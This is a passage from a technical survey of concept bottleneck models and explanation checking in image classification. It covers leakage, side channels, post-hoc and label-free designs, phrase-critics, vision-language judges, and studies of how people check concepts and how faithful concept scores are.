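$$P(A) = \frac{e^{2.80}}{e^{2.80} + e^{1.85}} \approx 0.72$$

The last column shows why the classifier chose A over B. The black wing adds 1.20 to A's score, but it also adds 0.80 to B's, so it contributes only 0.40 to A's lead. The beak counts in favour of B, even though the "curved beak" score is low. If that score rose above about 0.44 and the other two stayed the same, the answer would switch to B. The explanation "species A, because of its red belly and black wing" would be accurate but would leave out the beak, which is the concept most likely to change the answer.

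The design assumes that the concepts contain everything in the image that matters for the class. In probability notation, this is $y \perp x \mid c$, which means that once the concept values $c$ are known, the image $x$ gives no further information about the class $y$. If two species have the same belly, beak and wings, the three-concept model cannot tell them apart, even if their songs or legs differ.

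A linear label predictor cannot represent some rules even when the concepts fully determine the label. Suppose a bird belongs to a species exactly when it has either a red belly or a black wing, but not both. No choice of weights classifies all four combinations correctly, because a weighted sum cannot make a red belly count for the species when the wing is not black and against it when the wing is black. A small neural network could learn the rule, but then nobody could draw up a table like the one above. Koh and colleagues used a linear label predictor for birds and a three-layer network for knees.

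Debot and Marra (2025) name these two properties in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. A model has *functional interpretability* if a person can follow the step from its internal values to the class, and *representation interpretability* if all of those values have a human meaning. The knee model has only representation interpretability, while a linear layer applied to one unnamed neuron has only functional interpretability.

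### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three training regimes. Let $L_C$ measure the error in the concept scores and $L_Y$ the error in the class.

*Independent* training fits $g$ to the concept labels and, separately, fits $f$ to predict the class from the true concept labels. At prediction time, $f$ receives the scores from $g$ instead. Training optimizes these scores only to match the labels. However, the bird labels are all 0 or 1, so $f$ may receive intermediate scores, such as 0.6, that it never saw during training.

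*Sequential* training fits $g$ in the same way, then freezes it and fits $f$ to its actual outputs, so $f$ can adapt to flaws in the scores. If the "curved beak" score tends to be too low for species B, $f$ can learn to treat a 0.4 as strong evidence for B.

*Joint* training fits both parts at once by minimising

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda\, L_C\big(g(x),\, c\big)$$

Here the error in the predicted class also changes the concept scores. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the concept labels matter. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier with a narrow layer, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit, it approaches the sequential version.

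On CUB, the independent model misclassified 24.0% of the photographs, the sequential model 24.3% and the joint model 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the knee x-rays, all three versions did about as well as the ordinary network or better. This makes sense, since radiologists use the same ten features to assign the grade that the model predicts.

Joint training therefore seems a good choice for birds, especially as its concept error was no higher than that of the other two methods (3.1% against 3.4%). But it can cause leakage, where a concept score carries information about the species that the true label does not contain. Suppose that species A and C have identical concept labels. Joint training can still separate them by giving "red belly" a score of 0.95 for A and 0.75 for C. Concept accuracy does not suffer, because both scores count as "present".

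Saralajew and colleagues observed a clearer conflict in a model that computes each concept score from a small patch of the photograph. With joint training, the species accuracy obtainable from its scores rose from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. Koh and colleagues had chosen $\lambda$ to keep concept accuracy high. Their network also processed the whole bird, so its concept scores could track the species and still match the class-level labels. A model limited to small patches is less able to satisfy both objectives.

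Builders can limit leakage by rounding every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the label predictor. Researchers call the result a hard CBM, while a soft CBM passes on the probabilities. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) found that hard concepts lowered accuracy only slightly, from 67.5% to 67.3% on CUB and from 39.3% to 38.0% on CIFAR-100.

Park's own model also passes on only zeros and ones, but reached 72.4% on CUB. It first estimates which typical combination of concepts the image shows, such as black wings with a black body, and then predicts the individual concepts from that combination. Park designed it so that correcting one concept would update the others. But with class-level labels, estimating the combination may amount to recognising the species.

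### Adding a concept layer to a finished network

Training a whole network around a list of concepts is expensive, and many builders already have a network that works. A post-hoc CBM keeps that network frozen and replaces only its last step. Yuksekgonul and colleagues first obtain a direction $v_i$ for each concept, either by fitting a concept activation vector to labelled images or by passing a phrase through CLIP's text encoder. The concept score is the position of the image's activations $a(x)$ along that direction:

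$$s_i(x) = \frac{a(x) \cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert^2}$$

They then fit a linear label predictor with a penalty that drives most of its weights to zero, so that each class depends on only a few concepts. For the class "rose", the concepts with large weights included "flower", "thorns" and "red".

A post-hoc CBM is a new classifier that uses the original network's activations, so it does not explain the original network's answers. On CIFAR-100, the original network was right on 70.1% of images and the post-hoc CBM with Broden concepts on 52.0%, so the two must disagree on at least 18% of images. The post-hoc CBM's accuracy rose to 60.0% with 527 concepts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers", and directions from CLIP's text encoder.

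Label-free concept bottleneck models (CBMs) need no human concept labels. In the best-known version, from 2023, a language model writes a list of concepts and a filter removes unsuitable ones. Training then fits a layer on top of a frozen network so that each unit reproduces CLIP's similarity between the image and one concept. Finally, a sparse linear layer predicts the label from these units.

Tapli and colleagues found a structural flaw in this design. The concept layer multiplies the activations by a matrix $W_C$, and the label predictor multiplies the result by another matrix $W_F$. But two linear steps in a row amount to one:

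$$W_F\,(W_C\, a) = (W_F W_C)\, a = W a$$

If the list has at least as many concepts as the network has activations, the concept layer can keep all the information in the activations, and the label predictor can undo any mixing. The choice of concepts then hardly affects accuracy. Such models still classified over 85% of ImageNet100 correctly when the "concepts" were random strings or Roman law terms. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the named concepts were useful, although a "whiskers" score may still track whiskers. A short list does constrain a linear model, which is why the post-hoc CBM with 170 concepts lost so much accuracy.

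They fix this by computing the concept scores with two linear layers and setting negative values to zero between them. The matrices then no longer reduce to a single matrix, and using a list of irrelevant concepts lowers accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 percentage points.

Limiting the number of concepts behind each answer is another safeguard, and it keeps explanations readable. Shi and colleagues compared several designs with a budget of about five effective concepts. On CUB, the 2023 label-free model reached 31.4% accuracy and LM4CV reached 3.6%. VLG-CBM, which takes its concept labels from an object detector, reached 60.4%. Any accuracy LM4CV has without the limit must come from adding up many small contributions, which no reader could follow. Shi and colleagues' own model reached 58.8%. It replaces the usual label predictor with a second concept layer that scores the class name,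 and the class score adds up the concepts on which image and name agree most strongly.

### When the list is incomplete

A concept list is incomplete if it does not determine the class even when every value is correct. Sometimes counting the possible combinations of values is enough to show that a list is incomplete. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) includes a task that sorts photographs of celebrities into 256 classes using six yes-or-no concepts. Six concepts allow only 64 combinations, so no label predictor could separate all the classes from the concepts alone.

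Whether CUB's 112 concepts are enough to identify a bird's species depends on which labels one uses. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe the concepts as complete, which is true of the class-level labels because each species has its own combination. Saralajew and colleagues call CUB incomplete. They gave three kinds of classifier the workers' labels for each photograph, without the image, and the best one identified 37.5% of the birds. They do not treat this as an upper limit on accuracy, since the labels contain errors and an image can show differences of degree that yes-or-no labels cannot record. Still, CBMs that reach 70% or more on CUB seem to be using a good deal of information that the listed concepts, as seen in each photograph, do not supply.

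A builder with an incomplete list of concepts can accept lower accuracy so that every number that affects the class still has a name. The patch-based model of Saralajew and colleagues, trained on concept labels alone, is a rough example. It classifies 43% of species correctly on CUB. Few people would deploy a classifier that is wrong more than half the time, so most builders let the classifier use information beyond the named concepts.

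**Vectors instead of single scores.** A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector, typically of 16 numbers. For concept $i$, the network computes one vector for "present", $c_i^+$, and another for "absent", $c_i^-$. From the pair it estimates the probability $p_i$ that the concept is present, and it passes on the mixture

$$c_i = p_i\, c_i^+ + (1 - p_i)\, c_i^-$$

The label predictor receives the mixtures for all concepts, while the user sees only the probabilities. Both vectors depend on the image, which gives the model its additional capacity. Two photographs can both get a probability of 0.9 for "red belly" while the label predictor receives quite different numbers for them. On the celebrity task, the CEM was about five points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. On an artificial task with incomplete concepts, it beat CBMs with single scores by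 up to 45 points.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues still consider a CEM a bottleneck of named concepts, because concept labels shape every vector. As evidence, they trained a CEM on a quarter of the CUB concepts and found that a linear classifier could predict the other three quarters from its vectors with 94.3% accuracy. They take this as a sign that the vectors are interpretable. But it also shows that the vectors carry a great deal of information about concepts that are not on the list, even though each vector is labelled with a single listed concept, such as "white wings". They also found that photographs with similar "white wings" vectors tended to show the same kind of bird.

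Debot and Marra classify the CEM as a model with a side channel, a route by which unnamed information reaches the class. Measurements by Saralajew and colleagues support this. A CEM trained on class-level labels identified 76.9% of the birds, while a classifier given only the CEM's visible scores identified 69.7%. When the CEM was trained on labels for each photograph, it identified 67.5% and the classifier 52.2%.

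The additional capacity does not always help with what is missing, either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests models on images of artificial robots, where the researchers know exactly which concept they have left out. When the robots had types of feet absent from training, a probe fitted to those robots could read the shape of the feet from the CEM's vectors with 99% accuracy. A probe fitted to robots with familiar feet reached only 30% to 90% accuracy on the robots with new feet. The vectors contained the information, but in a form that did not carry over from familiar feet to new ones, and the CEM made little use of it.

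A hybrid concept bottleneck model keeps one score per concept and adds unnamed units as a side channel. In experiments by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, hybrids were about as accurate as concept embedding models, but correcting the hybrids' concept scores by hand had little effect on their predictions.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a hybrid that is easier to inspect. They fit the post-hoc CBM first and freeze it, then fit a second linear predictor on the network's activations, which adds to each class score without using named concepts. On CIFAR-100 this raised accuracy from 52.0% to 68.0%, close to the original model's 70.1%. In the example with two species, this unnamed part might add 0.3 to A and 1.5 to B, so that B wins by 3.35 to 3.10. An honest explanation would have to include the fact that the named concepts favoured A and the unnamed part outweighed them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues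 report that the unnamed part changes the prediction mainly where the concepts had given a wrong answer. They accept that it may dominate when the concept list is poor.

To measure how often this happens, Debot and Marra replace the side channel's output with a value that does not depend on the image, such as its average over the training data. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the predicted class stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored poorly. Debot and Marra also noticed that a side channel can make up for a weak label predictor as well as for missing concepts. For example, a linear model needs the side channel to apply the "red belly or black wing, but not both" rule, even though its list of concepts is complete.

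If the explanation matters, the frozen hybrid seems a better compromise than a CEM. It loses representation interpretability to the extent that its side channel contributes to the prediction, but a user can see that contribution in the same units as those of the named concepts. A CEM mixes the unnamed information into the named concepts' vectors, so no one can subtract it.

### Captions in place of a list

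Cagliyan and colleagues use sentences as the bottleneck, which avoids having to choose a list of concepts. For most datasets, a frozen vision-language model writes five captions for each image, prompted to describe colours, shapes, patterns and parts. A filter replaces any class name or family name with a neutral phrase such as "the object". A text classifier, which never receives the image, then predicts the class from each caption, and the model averages the results.

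This design reached 76.9% on CUB and 93.7% on a dataset of 101 dishes. It reached only 84.2% on a dataset of 102 flowers, while other CBMs exceed 94%, perhaps because the captions leave out what distinguishes similar flowers. A related design from 2025 reached 81.0% on CUB, but its classifier receives the image as well as the generated text, so it can use information that the text doesn't contain.

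Cagliyan and colleagues identify the concepts after training. They use gradients to propose influential phrases, delete each phrase from its caption and record how far the class score falls. They then group similar phrases into a short list for each class. A fall in the score is direct evidence that the classifier uses the phrase. The caption alone would not provide this evidence, because the text classifier is a large neural network with no table of weights that a person could read.

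They describe the design as free of leakage by construction. Training cannot change the captions to encode the class, so the claim is fair as far as training goes. But the captioning model may recognise a cardinal and write "black face" because cardinals have black faces, even if the photograph shows the bird from behind. Removing the word "cardinal" afterwards would not remove this leakage. The design also cannot help a hospital understand a classifier it already owns, since a caption bottleneck cannot be attached to an existing network.

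### What the bottleneck costs in accuracy

The fairest comparison sets a CBM beside an ordinary classifier built on the same type of network. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

| Source | Dataset and model | Through concepts | Ordinary classifier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | CUB, independent | 76.0 | 82.5 | 6.5 |
| Koh and colleagues | CUB, joint | 80.1 | 82.5 | 2.4 |
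| Yuksekgonul and colleagues | CIFAR-100, post-hoc | 52.0 | 70.1 | 18.1 |
| Shi and colleagues | CUB | 75.0 | 84.5 | 9.5 |
| Shi and colleagues | ImageNet | 81.9 | 83.9 | 2.0 |
| Tapli and colleagues | Places365 (scenes) | 35.4 | 47.3 | 11.9 |
| Tapli and colleagues | ImageNet100, older network | 85.5 | 91.3 | 5.8 |
| Tapli and colleagues | ImageNet100, strongest network | 96.1 | 96.6 | 0.4 |

The two sources from 2026 suggest that deciding through named concepts now lowers accuracy only slightly for everyday objects, but still substantially for bird species and scenes. Across seven datasets, Shi and colleagues found an average gap of 3.9 points. The gap on birds widened to 26 points (36.3% against 62.3%) when they used a general list of 15,000 concepts and did no training on bird photographs. They suggest that the list, despite its length, may lack the attributes that distinguish bird species.

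The source of the concept labels also matters. With the older network on ImageNet100, Tapli and colleagues cut the gap from nearly six points to about one by taking the labels from a different vision-language model. They also trained the label predictor to imitate the ordinary classifier's outputs, which added about three points on ImageNet100 and two on Places365. They caution that such models still need checking for leakage.

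Some recent designs reportedly lose almost no accuracy. *AnyBottle* (2026) selects a small set of concepts without manual labels and matches the ordinary classifier it learns from on most of six datasets. It falls short by up to two points on dog breeds and skin lesions, and beats that classifier on flowers. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds training penalties intended to reduce leakage, and on CUB the penalised versions had higher class accuracy than every unpenalised one. If that result holds more widely, at least part of the accuracy gap between bottleneck models and ordinary classifiers comes from poor training and not from the bottleneck.

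Accuracies from different papers are hard to compare. With the limit of five concepts, VLG-CBM scores 60.4% on CUB in experiments by Shi and colleagues and 75.8% in experiments by Cagliyan and colleagues, probably because the underlying networks differ. This 15-point difference is larger than all but one of the gaps in the table.

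## Checking that the named features are in the input

A sentence generator can cite a typical feature that the photograph doesn't show, as it did with the cardinal's black face. A language model can make the same mistake when it lists features from class names alone. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) gives the example of strawberries in a collection of sketches. A language model given only the word "strawberry" lists "red" and "green leaves", which a pencil drawing may not show.

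Models that do process the image still make this mistake. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) introduces 554 pairs of images, each with one normal image and one showing an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. On average, 16 vision-language models chose the right number for 91.6% of the normal images but only 49.5% of the edited ones. Majority votes of 25 people per image were right for 98.9% and 97.5%, though voting hides individual mistakes. On the edited images, the models gave the usual number in 39.1% of answers and another wrong number in 11.4%, so poor counting explains little of the gap.

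The models did worst when parts were missing. When an edit removed a part, such as one of an animal's four legs, they gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when an edit added parts. This is a problem for explanations because a model that falsely names a "black face" has also failed to notice that something is missing. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, which suggests that recognising the animal in the image is enough to trigger the usual answer. Warning the models that some images had unrealistic counts raised accuracy only to 53.8%. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) similarly reports that models often confidently confirmed that an object was present after the researchers had removed it from the image.

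### The phrase-critic

In 2018, Hendricks and colleagues tried to catch such errors by using one model to write explanations and another to check them. The generator writes 100 candidate sentences for a photograph and its predicted species. A rule-based program cuts each sentence into phrases such as "red beak" and "black face". A grounding model, which matches phrases to regions of an image, then searches the photograph for each phrase and returns the best-fitting box with a score for the fit. The grounding model was trained on Visual Genome, a large collection of images with labelled regions. It doesn't receive the predicted species, so it can't use the species to guess that a cardinal's face is black.

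The grounding model returns a box even when the feature is absent, so the score is the only sign that a phrase is false. But raw scores are hard to compare across phrases. A correct "yellow belly" may score much lower than a correct "yellow eye" because a belly has a less definite outline. The phrase-critic, a small neural network, corrects for this. It takes all the phrases in a sentence, with their boxes and scores, and computes a single number $S$ that measures how well the sentence fits the photograph.

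To train the critic, Hendricks and colleagues paired true sentences with false ones, ten for each photograph, and minimised

$$\max(0,\; S_{\text{false}} - S_{\text{true}} + 1)$$

This loss is zero only when the true sentence scores at least one point higher than the false one. If they score 1.2 and 0.7, respectively, the loss is 0.5, and training pushes the scores further apart.

The choice of false sentences mattered because sentences about other photographs were often too different to be useful for training the critic, or happened to be true of the bird in question. Hendricks and colleagues instead swapped attributes within true sentences, so that "yellow belly" might become "yellow beak" and "red head" might become "black head". To score these sentences correctly, the critic has to detect one wrong detail in a description that is otherwise right. The method assumes that the swapped version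 is false, which isn't always so. For example, a male cardinal's head is mostly red but partly black.

To choose an explanation, the system first discards sentences that have a low probability under the generator, then takes the remaining sentence with the highest critic score. Without the first step, it can choose a clumsy sentence that mentions the same long neck twice. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)*, give an example from an earlier version, using a photograph of a Brewer's blackbird. A sentence about a black bird with a white eye and a long black beak scored 1.46, while one about a blue bird with a yellow eye scored −2.88.

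For the 2018 version, workers on Mechanical Turk examined 2,000 test photographs and marked whether each phrase was true of the image. The study ran three times, and a phrase counted as correct if at least two of the three workers agreed. The paper's table and text give different figures for the share of sentences in which every phrase was correct, so both appear here.

| How the system chose the sentence | Correct phrases (%) | Fully correct sentences, table (%) | Fully correct sentences, text (%) |
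|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency alone | 76.64 | 52.10 | 51.49 |
| Average grounding score | 76.32 | 49.85 | 47.74 |
| Phrase-critic | 77.96 | 61.97 | 59.67 |

On either set of figures, the critic improved whole-sentence accuracy by eight to ten points. Ranking by the grounding model's raw scores did slightly worse than no check at all, so the gain came from training the critic, not just from locating the phrases. Oddly, the share of correct phrases rose by little more than one point. Hendricks and colleagues suggest that the critic does better on sentences because it learned to compare whole sentences. The critic may also have favoured shorter sentences, which have fewer phrases to get wrong.

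More than a third of the chosen sentences still contained a phrase that the workers did not confirm. In one failure, a bird with a black beak was holding a red fruit, and the explanation mentioned a red beak.

### Correcting a word and citing an absent feature

The critic can also find the error in a false sentence. Hendricks and colleagues tested this on FOIL, a dataset of images with correct captions and altered versions that each contain one mistake. After training on FOIL examples, the critic told correct captions from altered ones 87.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best earlier system. To find the wrong word, they deleted each word in turn and picked the one whose removal raised the critic's score most. This identified the wrong word in 73.72% of cases, compared with 39.80% for the grounding model alone. They then tried replacements for the wrong word and kept the one that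 scored highest. This restored the right word in 49.60% of cases, compared with 22.16% for the best earlier system.

These are large gains, but the errors were fairly crude. In the published examples, the wrong word names an object, such as a boat where the image shows a train (the two captions scored 0.25 and 0.71). Telling a red beak from an orange one is harder, and the success rate on FOIL is not a good guide to performance on such fine distinctions.

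Hendricks and colleagues also used low scores to explain why a bird does not belong to another species. The system finds the most similar photograph from the other species and takes the phrases that explain that photograph's classification. It scores each phrase against the original photograph and negates the one with the lowest score. In their examples, a cardinal is not a scarlet tanager because it doesn't have black wings, and a crested auklet is not a red-faced cormorant because it doesn't have a long flat bill.

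Contrasts like these help people learn to tell birds apart. However, a feature can score low even when the bird has it. The wings may be black but hidden behind a branch, or the grounding model may be bad at finding wings. A system that cites absent features should be able to distinguish them from features that are out of view, but the critic's single score does not separate the two.

### Models that explain and models that judge

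The separate generator and grounding model are now mostly of historical interest. A multimodal language model, which takes images and text and writes text, can classify a photograph and explain its answer in one step, and a second model can check the explanation. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with four models on images of flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects. Each model received one or five labelled examples of each of two to four classes, then classified a new image.

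They compared five formats. In one, the model gave only a label. In three others, it added a free-text explanation, a list of visible features, or a set of IF–THEN rules with a check of which rule the image satisfied. The strictest format required statements in description logic, a formal language for defining classes that software can check. A separate model, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, then rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, including whether the image supports every claim ("hallucination free") and whether the explanation covers everything important in the image ("textual groundedness").

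| Format | Accuracy, Qwen3 VL 8B (%) | Mean accuracy, other three models (%) | Hallucination free | Textual groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 95.1 | 93.3 | – | – |
| Free text | 92.7 | 93.9 | 4.46 | 3.62 |
| Feature list | 93.8 | 92.8 | 4.81 | 3.62 |
| IF–THEN rules | 92.4 | 92.2 | 4.77 | 3.70 |
| Description logic | 83.0 | 92.5 | 4.40 | 2.31 |

Average accuracy across the four models fell from 93.8% with labels only to 90.1% with description logic, the strictest format. Most of the fall comes from Qwen3 VL 8B, a small model. The other three lost less than a point on average, which could easily be chance. These results suggest a narrower conclusion than the one Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues draw, that explaining is harder than predicting alone. A hospital or a birding app is also unlikely to need description logic, and a plain list of features reduced accuracy only slightly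 and had the best hallucination score.

The hallucination score can be misleading on its own, because an explanation that mentions almost nothing has few claims that could be false. With description logic, Qwen3 VL 8B averaged 4.16 for avoiding false claims but only 1.06 for coverage and 1.09 for using specific details. Anyone who rewards a model for avoiding false claims should also measure how much it claims.

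To check the judge, three researchers rated 192 of the 4,608 explanations by hand, with two rating each one. The correlation between the judge's ranking and the human one was 0.741 for coverage but only 0.376 for false claims. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues attribute the lower figure to a ceiling effect, because most explanations scored close to 5, which left little to rank. That is probably part of the reason, but it is not very reassuring, since the judge is there to catch the few false claims. A judge that gave every explanation a 5 would catch none of them, and its scores would also be close to the human ratings most of the time.

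The judge also received the image to be classified without the labelled examples, so it could not check a claim such as that the flower has broader petals than the others. With a different judge model, adding the examples changed the ranking for false claims considerably (the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.427). The correlation between the two judge models' ratings was even lower, at 0.339, when neither received the examples.

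A more basic worry is that the judge may make the same mistakes as the explainer. It receives the predicted class along with the explanation. If recognising a rabbit leads one model to report two ears regardless of how many the image shows, it may lead another to approve the report. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues did not test for this, but it seems likely enough that a judge should pass a test on edited images before anyone relies on it.

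### Asking the judge better questions

Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, measured how often three small vision-language models wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether an object in a photograph had an attribute that was absent. The models were wrong 32% to 47% of the time for colours and 16% to 26% for materials. Small models like these would be unreliable for checking whether a named feature such as a "red belly" is in an image.

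Zhang and colleagues also asked the same questions with a blank grey image, to find out whether the models lean towards "yes" for certain words. The answers to the blank image predicted the errors barely better than always guessing the more common outcome. This result is compatible with the finding that models fall back on what is usual. If recognising the object triggers the usual answer, a test with a blank image would miss the effect because there is no object to recognise.

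Some of the apparent errors came from the labels. According to the labels, the models wrongly confirmed "steel" in 45.5% of cases, but 18 of the 20 objects in question did look metallic. Without the doubtful cases, the error rate fell to 4.5%. The same correction left the rate for "rubber" at 44.4%. An evaluation that does not separate vague words from false ones can therefore overstate the error rate tenfold for some attributes.

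The form of the question also matters. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned the attributes in CUB into multiple-choice questions about body parts. They rejected asking 312 yes-or-no questions about each bird, because always answering "no" would score well. Instead they asked, for example, for the wing colour, and offered alternatives that occur on the wings of other birds. They left out any alternative that was also true of the photograph, so that exactly one answer was right. They also gave partial credit for near misses, so for a brown wing "red" scored higher than "green".

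A judge also needs instructions about which errors count. *IntroConformal* (2026) prompts a model to check a caption claim by claim, which is a good way to find a single false phrase. But it instructs the model to flag wrong colours, shapes or markings only where they are critical to understanding the claim, and to ignore minor details. That is sensible for captions, but an explanation that separates two similar sparrows consists entirely of minor details, so the prompt would need to be much stricter.

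### What people can check

The obvious alternative is to have people check whether the features are in the image, and for rabbits' ears this clearly works better. Saralajew and colleagues found that many bird attributes are out of view in a given photograph, which is part of the reason they are harder to check.

The number of features also limits this check. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed 125 people photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms, and asked them to mark each of 8, 16 or 32 listed concepts as present or absent.

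| Concepts on the list | Present concepts that people recognised (%) | Median time per image (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7 | 17.4 |
| 16 | 61.0 | 27.5 |
| 32 | 56.8 | 46.2 |

Even with eight everyday concepts, people missed more than a quarter of those present. The usual concept bottleneck model for birds has 112 concepts. When participants weighed simplicity against accuracy to choose how many concepts they wanted, 82% picked 8, 16 or 32, and 6% picked 64.

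These misses often led people to predict the model's answer incorrectly. The interface added up the concepts each person marked to compute a score for each of four possible classes. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only images for which the correct marks would give the model's answer, so a perfect observer would have predicted it every time. With eight concepts, people's marks gave the model's answer 64.8% of the time. A control group that saw example images instead of concepts predicted the model's answer 60.0% of the time, and needed less time. The explanation was sound in every case, but errors in checking the features removed most of its advantage over example images.

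Careful observers can also disagree about vague attributes without anyone making a mistake. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, asked 89 people to label birds and say how certain they were. Each person described two photographs, covering all 28 groups of attributes in CUB, and could divide 100 points among the options in a group. Someone might be sure that a beak isn't rounded but unsure which other shape it is, and give 70 points to "dagger-shaped" and 30 to "pointed". A yes-or-no label would hide this uncertainty, and an explanation that cites a dagger-shaped beak would then count as either true or false, with nothing in between.

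The participants were unreliable judges of their own certainty. They tended to give too many points to likely options and too few to unlikely ones, and some were confident about wings that the photograph hid. They rarely chose "buff", a yellowish brown, even when it fit, perhaps because few people use the word. Collins and colleagues had deliberately included many photographs that classifiers get wrong, so ordinary photographs may be easier. Still, a presence check should probably use words that its observers know and let them decline to answer. In the user study in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), participants could answer "Not sure" to the question "Does this image show [concept]?"

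### Why a true description may not explain the decision

Even a fully successful check only compares a sentence with a photograph. It does not involve the classifier, so observers would give the same verdict if the classifier had recognised the cardinal by a watermark in the corner.

Human ratings do not fill this gap, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued. *Concepts from Representations* nevertheless asks volunteers in its user study whether there is a clear causal relationship between explanation and prediction, which they cannot tell by looking at the image.

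People also tend not to object when an explanation reveals a bad reason. In *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026), 59 people rated a simulated AI system that classified photographs of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not. Each explanation consisted of five other photographs that the system supposedly treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the original, that suggested the system relied on the background, which has nothing to do with the danger. An instruction video had warned them that too much similarity casts doubt on whether a system can handle new images. Yet the average rating was 55.0 out of 100 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied. Only five people clearly preferred the varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred the constant ones.

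*When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025), an earlier study with 33 participants, found a similar difficulty with features that matter less. Some explanations showed people doing various things on the tracks, suggesting that the system had learned that being on the tracks matters, not what the person is doing there. Participants rated these about as low as explanations that showed the same wrong action every time. They noticed whether the pictures matched, but seem to have drawn few conclusions about what the system had learned.

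In *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024) directly tested how much a description of the image reveals about the classifier. They compared captions from a program that has no access to the classifier with explanations written from the classifier's most influential neurons. After reading one or the other, people looked at a list of neurons with short descriptions and picked up to five that they thought had driven the decision. Switching off the chosen neurons changed the predicted class in 20% of cases when people had read a caption and in 66% when they had read an explanation based on neurons.

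The captions did better in another test, in which people covered the parts of the image that the text mentioned. Covering them changed the prediction in 50% of cases for captions and 88% for the other explanations. But a caption usually mentions the main object, and hiding that object would affect almost any classifier's prediction, whatever features of the object the classifier uses.

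## Checking that a concept score responds to the feature it names

A person can see whether a cardinal's belly is red, but can't tell from looking at the bird whether a model's "red belly" score measures that feature. Researchers have often used class accuracy as evidence that it does. But high accuracy from concept scores alone doesn't show that the scores measure the features they name, because a label predictor can do very well with scores that mean nothing.

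### Accurate answers from random scores

The Roman law terms that barely reduced a linear model's accuracy are one example. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives an earlier one, in which random concepts were used to predict whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The paper suggests that a longer list of random concepts works better because it carries more information about the image.

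Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, worked out how this can happen. They built post-hoc CBMs with random concept directions, so each "concept score" was a randomly weighted sum of the network's activations, and then trained only the label predictor.

Such a model can work because a network's activations do not all vary independently. Suppose a network has thousands of activations, but $m$ numbers are enough to describe them for any image. Each random sum is then one equation with $m$ unknowns. With at least $m$ sums, the equations almost certainly have a single solution, so the sums determine every activation. Solving the equations and applying the original classifier's weights are both linear steps, so a linear label predictor can do them in one.

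For example, suppose a network has three activations and the third always equals the sum of the other two, so that $m = 2$. The original classifier's score for some species is $a_1 - a_2$. Random weights produce two "concepts":

$$\text{red belly} = a_1 + 2a_2 + a_3 = 2a_1 + 3a_2$$

$$\text{curved beak} = 3a_1 - a_2 + a_3 = 4a_1$$

The label predictor can then recover the species score exactly:

$$a_1 - a_2 = \tfrac{5}{12}\,\text{curved beak} - \tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{red belly}$$

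Neither number measures a beak or a belly, so these weights would mislead readers into concluding that a curved beak counts for the species and a red belly counts against it.

The exact result requires that the activations lie in a flat $m$-dimensional space, that the original classifier's last step is linear, and that any function applied to the random sums is reversible. Real activations more plausibly lie near a curved surface. For that case, Schmalwasser and colleagues rely on a known theorem that the number of sums needed grows in proportion to $m$ but only with the logarithm of the number of activations. The label predictor may then have to be nonlinear. They acknowledge that some networks may not satisfy the curved-surface assumption either.

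In experiments on everyday images, birds and artificial shapes, even a linear label predictor approached the accuracy of the unrestricted classifier as the number of random scores grew. Post-hoc concept bottleneck models using real concepts did only marginally better than those using the same number of random directions.

Accuracy is only somewhat more informative when the concept layer is nonlinear. With a list of irrelevant concepts, the nonlinear model of Tapli and colleagues still achieved about 60% accuracy on ImageNet100, where guessing would achieve 1%.

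To measure what concept scores mean separately from accuracy, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a set of artificial images of objects such as a "red striped square", for which every concept label is known. They call concept scores faithful if they match the true labels on the task's images as closely as possible. This definition does not cover how the classifier uses the scores.

They compared two label predictors. One was fitted to the model's own concept scores, as usual. The other applied the true rule that connects concepts to classes, and so treated each score as a measure of the concept it names.

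| Source of the concept scores | Concepts right (%) | Classes right, fitted predictor (%) | Classes right, true rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images like the task's | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, several objects that all share the concept | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| True labels, several objects, at least one with the concept | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 77 | 100 | 21 |
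| True labels with 25% random errors | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Labels from the detector Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

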